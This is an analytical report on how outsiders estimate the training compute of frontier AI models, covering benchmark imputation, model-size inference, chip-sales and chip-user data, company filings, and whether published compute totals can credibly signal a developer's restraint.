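In a September 2026 summary of its main findings, Epoch AI puts the training compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP. This is only about 9% above the mid-2025 figure for Grok 3, so the estimates are too close to tell which model took more compute. If xAI built Grok 4 on Grok 3, Epoch AI's counting rule would include all of Grok 3's training in the total, leaving only about 4e25 FLOP for the new training, which seems very little for a new flagship. Epoch AI may have since lowered its Grok 3 figure, or xAI may have started from a different base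 model.

### Reading compute from test scores

When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI falls back on benchmark imputation, which means inferring a model's training compute from its test scores. It has applied the method in four steps:

1. Collect scores on many tests, both for models whose training compute is known and for the model in question.
2. For each test, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using only the models with known totals.
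3. Find the point on each curve that matches the unknown model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of the results across all the tests.

The curve is S-shaped because very small models can only guess, while very large ones approach full marks. A made-up example shows how the third step works. Suppose that scores on a four-option multiple-choice test follow

**score = 25 + 75 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.5 × (log₁₀ C − 24)))**

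where *C* is training compute in FLOP. A model that guesses would score 25%, and one trained with 1e24 FLOP would score 62.5%. If an unknown model scored 86%, the curve would put its training compute at about 1e25 FLOP.

Epoch AI used this method to estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained with 3.6e25 FLOP. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the model had cost "a few $10M's to train". At Denain and Wu's central price, 3.6e25 FLOP would cost about $79 million, so Epoch's estimate is plausible but may be two or three times too high.

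To measure the error, Epoch AI refitted the curves without certain models that had known compute totals, then compared its estimates for them with the true figures. It left out four models one at a time, then the three Llama 3 sizes together.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 times too high |
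| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B (family left out) | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 70B (family left out) | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B (family left out) | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2 times too high |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, and Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. That accuracy is quite good for a method that uses only test scores, although seven comparisons are few. It is less good for deciding which models are above a legal threshold, because two of the seven, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, were trained with less than the EU's 1e25 FLOP but have imputed totals above it.

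The test also covers only models whose developers published enough to check. Closed models may differ from these, for example in how efficiently their developers train them.

### Why imputed totals go wrong

Developers keep finding ways to get the same scores from less compute. Published estimates of this gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about 3 to 6 times a year, with wide uncertainty. If a new model improved at that rate, a curve relating scores to compute, fitted to models a year older, would overestimate its training compute by a factor of 3 to 6. If the models were two years older, the factor would be 9 to 36.

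Epoch AI reduced this problem by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also chose not to estimate compute for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model was newer than the others and probably used less compute than its scores suggested. Differences in efficiency between developers at the same date are harder to correct for. They may explain the error in the DeepSeek-V2 estimate, since its developer got unusually good scores from little compute.

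Distillation has a similar effect. A student model's scores partly reflect its teacher's training, so an estimate based on those scores may be much larger than the compute used to train the student. Amodei ruled this out for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writing that Anthropic had not trained it in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model, but few developers disclose this much about their closed models.

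Reinforcement learning for reasoning is a bigger obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that it can let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, so older curves could be wrong by about a factor of ten. Reasoning models also score higher because they use extra compute on each answer, so Epoch AI doesn't impute totals for them. Most leading models released since 2025 are reasoning models, so the method no longer covers the models that people most want to know about.

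Easy tests make the estimate less reliable even when training methods haven't changed. On the made-up curve above, a rise in score from 60 to 62% raises the imputed compute by 18%, while a rise from 96 to 98% triples it. Near the top of the scale, a few badly worded questions could therefore change the estimate more than a real difference between two models would. Harder tests help, but a new test can't be used until people have run it on enough models with known compute.

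Imputed totals are also unsuitable for studying how training compute relates to capability. Epoch AI tells researchers to exclude them from such studies, and its database has a field for the estimation method so that they can. The imputed values come from the curve relating scores to compute, so including them would make compute look like a better predictor of scores than it is. It would also hide gains in efficiency. If a developer matched an older model's scores with a fifth of the compute, imputation would give the two models about the same total.

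### Estimating a model's size

Some researchers try to estimate a closed model's parameter count, one of the two inputs to the formula for counting operations. They have traditionally inferred it from the model's speed and price. To produce a token, the chips must read every active parameter from memory, so a larger model is slower and more expensive to run on the same hardware. Eight H100 chips can together read about 27 trillion bytes a second. If a model running on them uses one byte per parameter and produces 100 tokens a second for a single user, it can have at most about 270 billion active parameters.

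An outsider estimating a model's size from its speed doesn't know how many chips the developer uses for each copy of the model, how many users share them, or whether software lets the model produce several tokens for each reading of memory. Estimates from price also depend on the developer's profit margin, which is unknown too. *GPT 4.5* compares OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.5, $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Prices 10 to 15 times as high probably mean that GPT-4.5 is much larger, but not necessarily 10 to 15 times as large. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty of estimates from speed and price at a factor of 2 or more.

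Developers' programming interfaces can also reveal technical details of their models. In 2024, researchers found that some interfaces returned enough information about a model's next-token scores to calculate its width. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for more restricted interfaces. The method estimates the width, then uses it and the delay before the model's first token to estimate the number of layers and parameters. On open models with more than 3 billion parameters, its parameter estimates were off by 53% on average. Closed services may be harder because the delay also depends on chips and network traffic that outsiders can't see.

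Li's own method tests a model's recall of obscure facts. Better training can improve a small model's reasoning, but a fact such as the founding year of a little-known museum has to take up space in the parameters. Earlier research suggests that a model can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, removed 89 that were ambiguous, and tested 93 open models with known sizes. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Newer models did not clearly outperform older ones of the same size, so efficiency gains should distort this method much less than they distort imputation from ordinary tests.

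When Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the 90% range was a factor of 3.2 either way. These figures somewhat understate the error, because Li had excluded models that refused too many questions or had lost knowledge in post-training. Scores rise 16 points for each tenfold increase in size, so a model that lost 5 points by declining to answer would have its estimated size halved. Li's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, and Li attributes the fall to more frequent refusals, not to smaller models.

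*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses a related idea to set a lower bound on a model's size. The method gives a model fragments of well-known texts and checks how often it predicts the next token correctly, since larger models memorise more. For closed models, the bounds rank larger and smaller products from the same company in the expected order. They also suggest that some developers have greatly increased model size across generations, while others have kept it below a limit.

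None of these methods gives a training compute total without an estimate of the number of tokens. Li's method also measures total parameters, whereas the formula needs active ones. Take GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, which Li puts at about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. If it uses as small a share of its parameters at a time as DeepSeek-V3 (5.5%) and trained on as many tokens (14.8 trillion), the bottom of the range gives:

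6 × 0.055 × 1.5e12 × 14.8e12 ≈ 7e24 FLOP

If it uses as large a share as Jamba 1.6 (24%) and trained on as many tokens as Llama 4 Scout (40 trillion), the top gives:

6 × 0.24 × 15.1e12 × 40e12 ≈ 9e26 FLOP

The second figure is more than 100 times the first, and neither includes reinforcement learning. Size estimates are more useful for comparing models from one developer, which may share a design, than for working out how much compute any of them took to train.

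### Whether GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Each numbered GPT model had taken about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer, a publication about AI, calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released six months earlier.

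Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. They then found reasoning methods that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a hypothetical in which OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. The new methods could have given the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

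OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or spent the whole saving on more post-training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and spare compute for the necessary experiments. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had expected a GPT-5 since 2023. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as "a big disaster".

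This reasoning explains why OpenAI might have trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but it isn't direct evidence that OpenAI did so. The conclusion depends on how much OpenAI had increased post-training by August 2025. In Epoch AI's example, post-training spending would have to rise from $2 million to about $180 million before GPT-5 cost as much to train as GPT-4.5. If spending had kept growing tenfold every four months, it would have reached that level in about eight months, and GPT-5 came out 11 months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. Growth had probably slowed by then, but outsiders can't measure by how much.

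Epoch AI calls its conclusion "very likely" but concedes that the exact numbers are uncertain. It gives no FLOP total for GPT-5 and says the tenfold saving is a rough figure, based on limited data, that varies from test to test. Its confidence seems reasonable for a comparison between GPT-4.5, which was OpenAI's largest model, and GPT-5, which was faster and much cheaper to use. The same confidence would be too high for a claim about the size of the difference, since the hardware range for GPT-4.5 alone spans a factor of almost five.

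OpenAI has not published total training compute for GPT-5 or GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's essay quotes no confirmation from the company that GPT-5 took less. OpenAI later described the training run for GPT-6 Astra as its largest ever, which fits Epoch AI's forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's later statements don't settle whether GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training runs. Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's overall spending on R&D compute seems to have grown. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of OpenAI's projections, that this spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

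### How much of the frontier the estimates cover

Most models in Epoch AI's database lack the inputs for the hardware formula. Of the 3,731 models, 23% have a chip count, 15% have a training time, and only 2% have the type of utilisation figure Epoch AI prefers. Coverage is better for models Epoch AI considers notable, such as those that were state of the art or widely cited. It had a compute value for 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023 (63%).

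The table groups the 33 entries in the mid-2025 list of the largest models by the main evidence for each compute estimate. The grouping is approximate because some entries mix several kinds of evidence.

| Main evidence | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter and token counts | 7 | Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B |
| A total stated by the developer | 1 | Inflection-2 |
| Hardware, cost or a ratio to another model | 6 | GPT-4, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
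| Test scores, alone or with other evidence | 9 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| Comparison with similar models | 2 | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| No figure, but probably above 1e25 FLOP | 8 | o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Only the estimates in the first two groups, about a quarter of the list, are based on a stated total or on a count of parameters and tokens. Epoch AI labelled 9 of the 33 entries High-precision, 14 Low-precision and 10 Speculative. It named another 22 models that it believed were below 1e25 FLOP, but it could not confidently rule out that they were above it.

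Some of the reasons for listing models that have no compute figure are weak. Epoch AI listed GPT-4.1 because it performed better than GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by the time GPT-4.1 was released. A few months later, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 had outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute, so a better score is poor evidence of a larger training run.

These gaps carry over into studies that use the data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which takes its figures on notable models from Epoch AI, reports that parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years while training compute has kept rising. It warns that the parameter trend probably understates real growth, because the leading companies have stopped reporting. The compute trend is more reliable, since researchers can estimate compute without a developer's help, but some of those estimates come from test scores.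 The report also notes that its comparison of American and Chinese models can't be fully substantiated for recent years, because American developers have not reported their compute.

The record is thinnest for 2026. Epoch AI's summary from September of that year still listed Grok 4, then 14 months old, as the largest known training run, even though it said training compute for frontier language models was growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 3e27 FLOP by then. Developers probably kept training larger models, and the record lacks estimates for them.

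Later publications had not filled the gap by early December 2026. None of the ten items listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* offered, in its title or description, a training compute total for a closed model from that year. One was a test of GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on office tasks. Several others were about chip shipments, data centres and what Anthropic and OpenAI spend on compute, topics that outsiders can study without knowing anything about a particular model.

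## Limits set by chips, power and accounts

Even when a developer says nothing about a model, outsiders can often calculate a compute ceiling, which is the most training compute the developer's chips could have delivered in a given time. They can do this because a developer has to buy or rent chips, house and power them, and pay the bills, and much of this leaves traces in other companies' records.

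### A worked ceiling

The calculation uses the hardware formula, but with every chip the developer had available. Suppose a company has 200,000 Nvidia H100s and could have trained on them for 100 days. At 40% utilisation of the peak 16-bit speed:

200,000 × 9.89e14 × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 6.8e26 FLOP

That is more than 30 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. But the result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation and number of days.

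Epoch AI studied 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest of its time, and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It also calculated that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods.

Epoch AI's central estimates are that better methods make a given amount of compute go 3 times further each year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing. Together, they make the same budget go about 4.05 times further. For a fixed finishing date, what a run of *L* years achieves is therefore proportional to

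***L* × 4.05^(−*L*)**

A longer training run gets more computing time but starts earlier, with older chips and methods. The best length is 1 ÷ ln 4.05 ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's median estimate. Epoch AI's 90% range is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The table gives the ceiling for the same 200,000 chips over different periods. The columns cover utilisation rates from 20 to 60%, the range Erben and colleagues consider usual.

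| Training time | 20% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 60% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.0e26 | 2.1e26 | 3.1e26 |
| 100 days | 3.4e26 | 6.8e26 | 1.0e27 |
| 8.6 months | 8.9e26 | 1.8e27 | 2.7e27 |
| 14.2 months | 1.5e27 | 3.0e27 | 4.4e27 |

The highest figure is more than 40 times the lowest. Only the highest is a limit that the company almost certainly didn't exceed, and it needs to be doubled if the company may have trained with 8-bit numbers.

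The same method gives rough estimates for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI said it trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. An Nvidia GB200 has about 2.53 times the peak speed of an H100. If OpenAI used GB200s at 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would have delivered about 8.6e26 FLOP in 100 days, or 2.3e27 in 8.6 months. OpenAI gave only a lower bound on the number of chips, so neither figure is a ceiling.

### From chips sold to chips in use

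Few developers say how many chips they have, so Epoch AI tracks sales by the companies that make them. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes its dataset, which covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and draws on earnings reports, company statements, analysts and the press. When the dataset was released on 8 January 2026, the total was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which would need over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

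H100-equivalents let different chips be added together on a common scale. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), so one Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3. Because the measure uses theoretical peak speed, two fleets with the same total may perform differently in practice.

A second dataset, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth. But ownership is a poor guide to how much compute most frontier developers can use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent nearly all their capacity from cloud companies, while much of Google's and Meta's hardware is used for other work.

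Some chips that companies have bought are also not yet running. Epoch AI assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters. CoreWeave, a cloud company, once reported taking about three months after delivery to start earning money from hardware, and later cut this to weeks. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months after delivery.

### The AI Chip Users explorer

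Epoch AI launched a third dataset on 9 September 2026 to estimate who uses the chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these values for five American developers at the end of 2025. The values include chips used for research, training and inference (running finished models, mostly for customers).

| Developer | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
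| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | Google's chips and an estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | A rival's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | Meta's chips and an estimate of the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | Company statements, filings and satellite images |

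Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a slightly higher median for SpaceXAI, 635,000, with a range of 587,000 to 787,000.

Epoch AI produces the ranges by repeating each calculation many times with different plausible inputs, as Denain and Wu did, and reporting the middle 90% of the results. It admits to "some guesswork" in choosing the inputs, so the ranges depend on its judgement.

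OpenAI's estimate is the best supported of the four largest because the company has published year-end figures for its data centre capacity. It reported 0.2 gigawatts for 2023 and 0.6 for 2024, and expected 1.9 for 2025. No other frontier developer has released such a series.

Converting gigawatts into chips requires knowing which chips they power. Including its share of the power for the server and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a GB200 about 2,090. One gigawatt could run about 690,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to match the computing power of 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold that year.

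It is also unclear whether OpenAI's gigawatt figure covers the computing equipment alone or the whole site, which uses 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power because of cooling and other needs. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that it covers only the equipment, partly because the other reading would give OpenAI surprisingly few chips.

Press reports of OpenAI's spending provide a second estimate. Epoch AI calculates 1.64 million H100-equivalents from a cloud bill of $16.3 billion in 2025 and typical rental prices, which is within 6% of the estimate from power. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 and 384,000.

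The power figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI had an interest in making its competitor look smaller, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch also has some physical evidence from an Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, which it estimates held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s.

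For Google DeepMind and Meta, the main problem is estimating how much of the parent company's chips the AI lab uses. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine learning compute served its cloud business in 2025, but some of that half runs DeepMind's own models for business customers. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share of Google's total at 32 to 67%. Meta needs many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for users, and Epoch AI puts the frontier lab's share at 33 to 80%, an estimate it calls rough and "vibe-sy".

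Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The range reflects uncertainty about the installation delay. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide if the delay was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two. Epoch AI describes these figures as more tentative than its usual data. Including the uncertainty in OpenAI's own fleet would widen the range to about 8 to 18%.

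These values also go out of date quickly. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, and the company planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026. A ceiling based on the end-2025 figures would be much too low for a model that OpenAI trained in late 2026.

### Claims that are too high or too low

A ceiling is good evidence against an exaggerated claim. If the company with 200,000 H100s claimed to have trained a model with 5e27 FLOP in 100 days, its chips would have had to run at nearly three times their peak 16-bit speed, or one and a half times their peak 8-bit speed. The claim would be false unless the company had other chips that outsiders had not counted.

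Suppose the company says that its largest run took only 1e26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, all its chips together could finish that run in 15 days. The company might have spent the other 85 days serving customers, running experiments, or training a much larger model that it kept secret. The ceiling is compatible with all of these, so outsiders can't use it to refute a claim that is too low.

The gap is larger for real fleets. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have delivered about 5.9e27 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. Claims that its largest model of the period took 1e26 FLOP or 1e27 FLOP would both have been well below that ceiling.

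A large gap between a developer's computing capacity and the compute it discloses for a training run can have an innocent explanation. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would train frontier models on it. Its largest disclosed run of 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 GPUs. An outsider who assumed that Meta had used the whole cluster would have overestimated that run's compute by a factor of about three.

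### Telling training from serving

To catch an understated compute total, outsiders would need to know what the chips were doing. Satellite images mainly help them estimate when a site started running and how large it was. SpaceX's published figures did not make clear when each phase of Colossus 2, its data centre near Memphis, came online, but Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that the site still had only its first 110,000 GPUs in January 2026.

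Images can't identify who is using the chips. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 GPUs, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October. The buildings would look much the same from above whichever company was using them, and whether it was training a model or serving customers.

Permits mostly show what a company plans to build. An application to install generators or a substation usually lists the equipment's capacity, so it can indicate how much power a site may eventually use, often before any chips arrive. The company may build later than planned, or not at all.

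Electricity readings would be more useful, because busy chips draw more power than idle ones. They could show that a data centre was running when the company claimed it was unused. Distinguishing training from inference would be harder, because both keep chips busy. The chips in one large training run work through each batch together, so their power use might rise and fall in step, while demand for inference varies with the time of day. Someone with detailed readings could perhaps recognise the difference.

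Reinforcement learning would make it difficult to distinguish training from serving customers, because much of this training consists of generating text, which a model also does for customers. Epoch AI's explorer estimates how many chips each developer had available. It doesn't model how busy they were or try to separate the two uses.

### What company accounts add

A developer's accounts provide the best public evidence of how it divides its compute. Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. Compute was Anthropic's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

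Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates how Anthropic divided its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, of which it recorded $2.38 billion as the cost of serving paying customers. The article estimates that free use of Claude cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and the company's own use of its models.

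The remainder still combines very different work, including training runs and employees' use of Claude to write software. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. The filing also does not give the company's capacity in gigawatts or the share of each type of chip.

OpenAI has also filed for a share sale, but confidentially. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that OpenAI has postponed the listing to 2027. Its audited results for 2025 still became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. They show costs of $34 billion, nearly half of which went to Microsoft. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $8 billion on R&D compute that year,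 roughly half of its total compute bill.

Outsiders can learn less from accounts when a developer belongs to a larger company. Alphabet, Google's parent, reports a $16.76 billion expense for 2025 that is mainly shared AI research but also includes philanthropy and legal costs. SpaceX's prospectus combines xAI with the social network X. Epoch AI could only infer from changes in the reported computing expenses that xAI probably spent $1 billion to $2 billion on rented chips in 2025, enough to rent about 57,000 to 114,000 H100s all year at $2 an hour each.

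### Why audited accounts carry more weight

False claims about compute are harder to sustain in a developer's financial accounts than in a blog post, where few outsiders could disprove them. Auditors compare a company's accounts with its contracts, invoices and bank records. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, and deliberate fraud is a crime. A developer hiding a large compute bill would also need its suppliers' accounts to match the false figure. Nvidia wrote in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting its chips through cloud companies. Epoch AI thinks this was very likely OpenAI.

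Anthropic's filing also let outsiders check the press reports they had been relying on. Epoch AI had used a reported figure of $6.8 billion for the company's cloud spending in 2025, and allowed for an error of 20% either way. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on the prospectus that gives $7.3 billion for computing capacity. The earlier figure was only about 7% lower, though the two may not cover exactly the same costs.

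Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the information in the prospectus is incomplete and may change, and that regulators have not judged its accuracy. Half-year figures in such documents are also usually unaudited, unlike full-year figures.

Even accurate accounts would not show how many FLOP went into a particular model. At the prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu assumed for other companies, Anthropic's $5.93 billion would buy about 2.6e27 FLOP, with a range of 1.1e27 to 4.9e27. If final training runs took the same share as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, those runs would have used about 2.5e26 to 6e26 FLOP, based on the central estimate. Anthropic could have put nearly all of that into one model or divided it among several.

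Spending also may not show how much compute a company used. Anthropic records the expense as capacity becomes available, and must make many of its payments whether or not it uses the chips, so a quarter in which it left chips idle could look much the same in its accounts as one in which it trained at full speed. Its future commitments are better evidence of what it expects to need. Hindustan Times reports that since the end of 2025 Anthropic has committed $417 billion to computing and infrastructure, under agreements lasting 1 to 20 years.

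### Evidence from inside a developer

Outsiders need access to a developer's own records to distinguish training from other work with any confidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that the public should be able to follow. Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor such measures.

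METR, an independent organisation that studies AI risks, spent 11 weeks between August and October examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evidence METR reviewed included data on training compute. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, and was "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

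Nobody could have reached that conclusion from chip counts or published accounts, which don't separate training runs from other research. But readers can't fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

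## Whether a published total can make restraint believable

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they had delayed training to work on safety, and the heads of both companies called for the industry to slow down. A competitor that believes them may slow down too, but if the claims are false, it loses ground without any benefit. josefely (2026) argues in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that it doesn't work for only one side to slow down, and surveys ways for each side to check on the other.

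A developer might try to convince its rivals by publishing its training compute totals. For that to work, five premises have to hold:

1. The figure is true.
2. It covers the work that matters.
3. Outsiders would notice if it were false.
4. Less compute means slower progress.
5. Rivals learn the figure in time to respond.

### Whether the figure is true

A developer that wants its rivals to slow down has a reason to understate its compute, and publishing a low number requires no sacrifice. The best reply is that a false number could harm the developer later.

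Economists call an action a costly signal if someone making a false claim would lose too much by taking it. In Michael Spence's 1973 example, employers can infer something about a worker from a degree because able students find it easier to earn one. The political scientist James Fearon later distinguished losses that a government takes up front, such as the expense of moving troops, from losses that it suffers only if it goes back on its word. A developer takes an up-front loss when it delays a training run. It loses almost nothing by publishing a total, so the total is a costly signal only if the developer expects to be punished for a false one.

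To deter lying, the expected punishment has to outweigh the gain. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A false claim that persuaded a rival to pause for six weeks could therefore change which company was ahead.

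Legal liability is the most serious penalty, so rivals have more reason to believe a figure in a financial filing than the same figure in an essay. Anthropic mentioned its latest training delay in its prospectus in October, a month before Amodei wrote about it, according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*. The blog post is scathing about the delay but still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because lying in a prospectus carries legal risk.

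Employees who know the real figures could also expose a lie, but they may keep quiet if they could lose their jobs for speaking out. Weil, Arnold and Bullock argued in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report* that California should protect people who disclose risks to public safety even when nobody has broken a law or a company policy. This protection would matter because a false compute figure in a blog post may not clearly break either.

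A developer caught lying would also find it harder to persuade anyone the next time. But in the meantime, claiming restraint can improve the developer's reputation, whether or not the claim is true. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its delay made headlines, though techtrenches.dev notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

### Whether it covers the work that matters

Even a true total for a released model leaves out experiments and unreleased models, so it can fall while the developer's research speeds up.

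Developers could publish their R&D compute as well, but someone would then have to decide which research counts. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. They admit that this category is hard to define precisely and has many edge cases. Teaching a model to check its own answers, for example, could make it both safer and better at mathematics.

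Percentages can also mislead, because R&D's share of a developer's compute can fall while the amount it uses grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. But OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, so even if the R&D share had fallen from 80% to 50%, R&D compute would have grown to about 2.5 times its 2024 level. To judge whether a developer was showing restraint, rivals would need to know its total compute as well as how it was divided.

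More safety work can raise a compute total. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it introduced in August 2026 adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference, so closer monitoring could raise a total based on chip-hours.

### How long a false claim could go unnoticed

Suppose a developer says that it is holding its largest training run at the same size, but secretly keeps up with the industry. Pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and its latest figure for frontier training is about fivefold. After *t* years, the developer's real total is 5^*t* times the one it claims. An outside estimate contradicts the claim only when that gap is larger than the estimate's margin of error:

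**months until the gap exceeds the error = 12 × ln(error factor) ÷ ln(yearly growth)**

For an error factor of 3, this gives 12 × 1.10 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 8 months. An honest developer would also have to hold its compute flat for about that long before an outside estimate could distinguish it from a developer that had followed the trend.

The table uses the error factors for Epoch AI's three confidence grades. In the last column, the developer claims to have halved its growth to 2.5 times a year instead of stopping it, so the gap only doubles each year.

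| Error either way | Claims flat compute, trend 5 times a year | Claims flat compute, trend 4 times a year | Claims 2.5 times a year, trend 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Confident) | 8 months | 10 months | 19 months |
| 10 times (Likely) | 17 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 31 times (Speculative) | 26 months | 30 months | 59 months |

These times are optimistic. They are based on the assumptions that growth is steady, that outsiders know the developer's starting total, and that they can make a new estimate at any time. In practice, outsiders usually have to wait for a new model before they can make another estimate, and they have no good estimates for many of the leading closed models of 2026.

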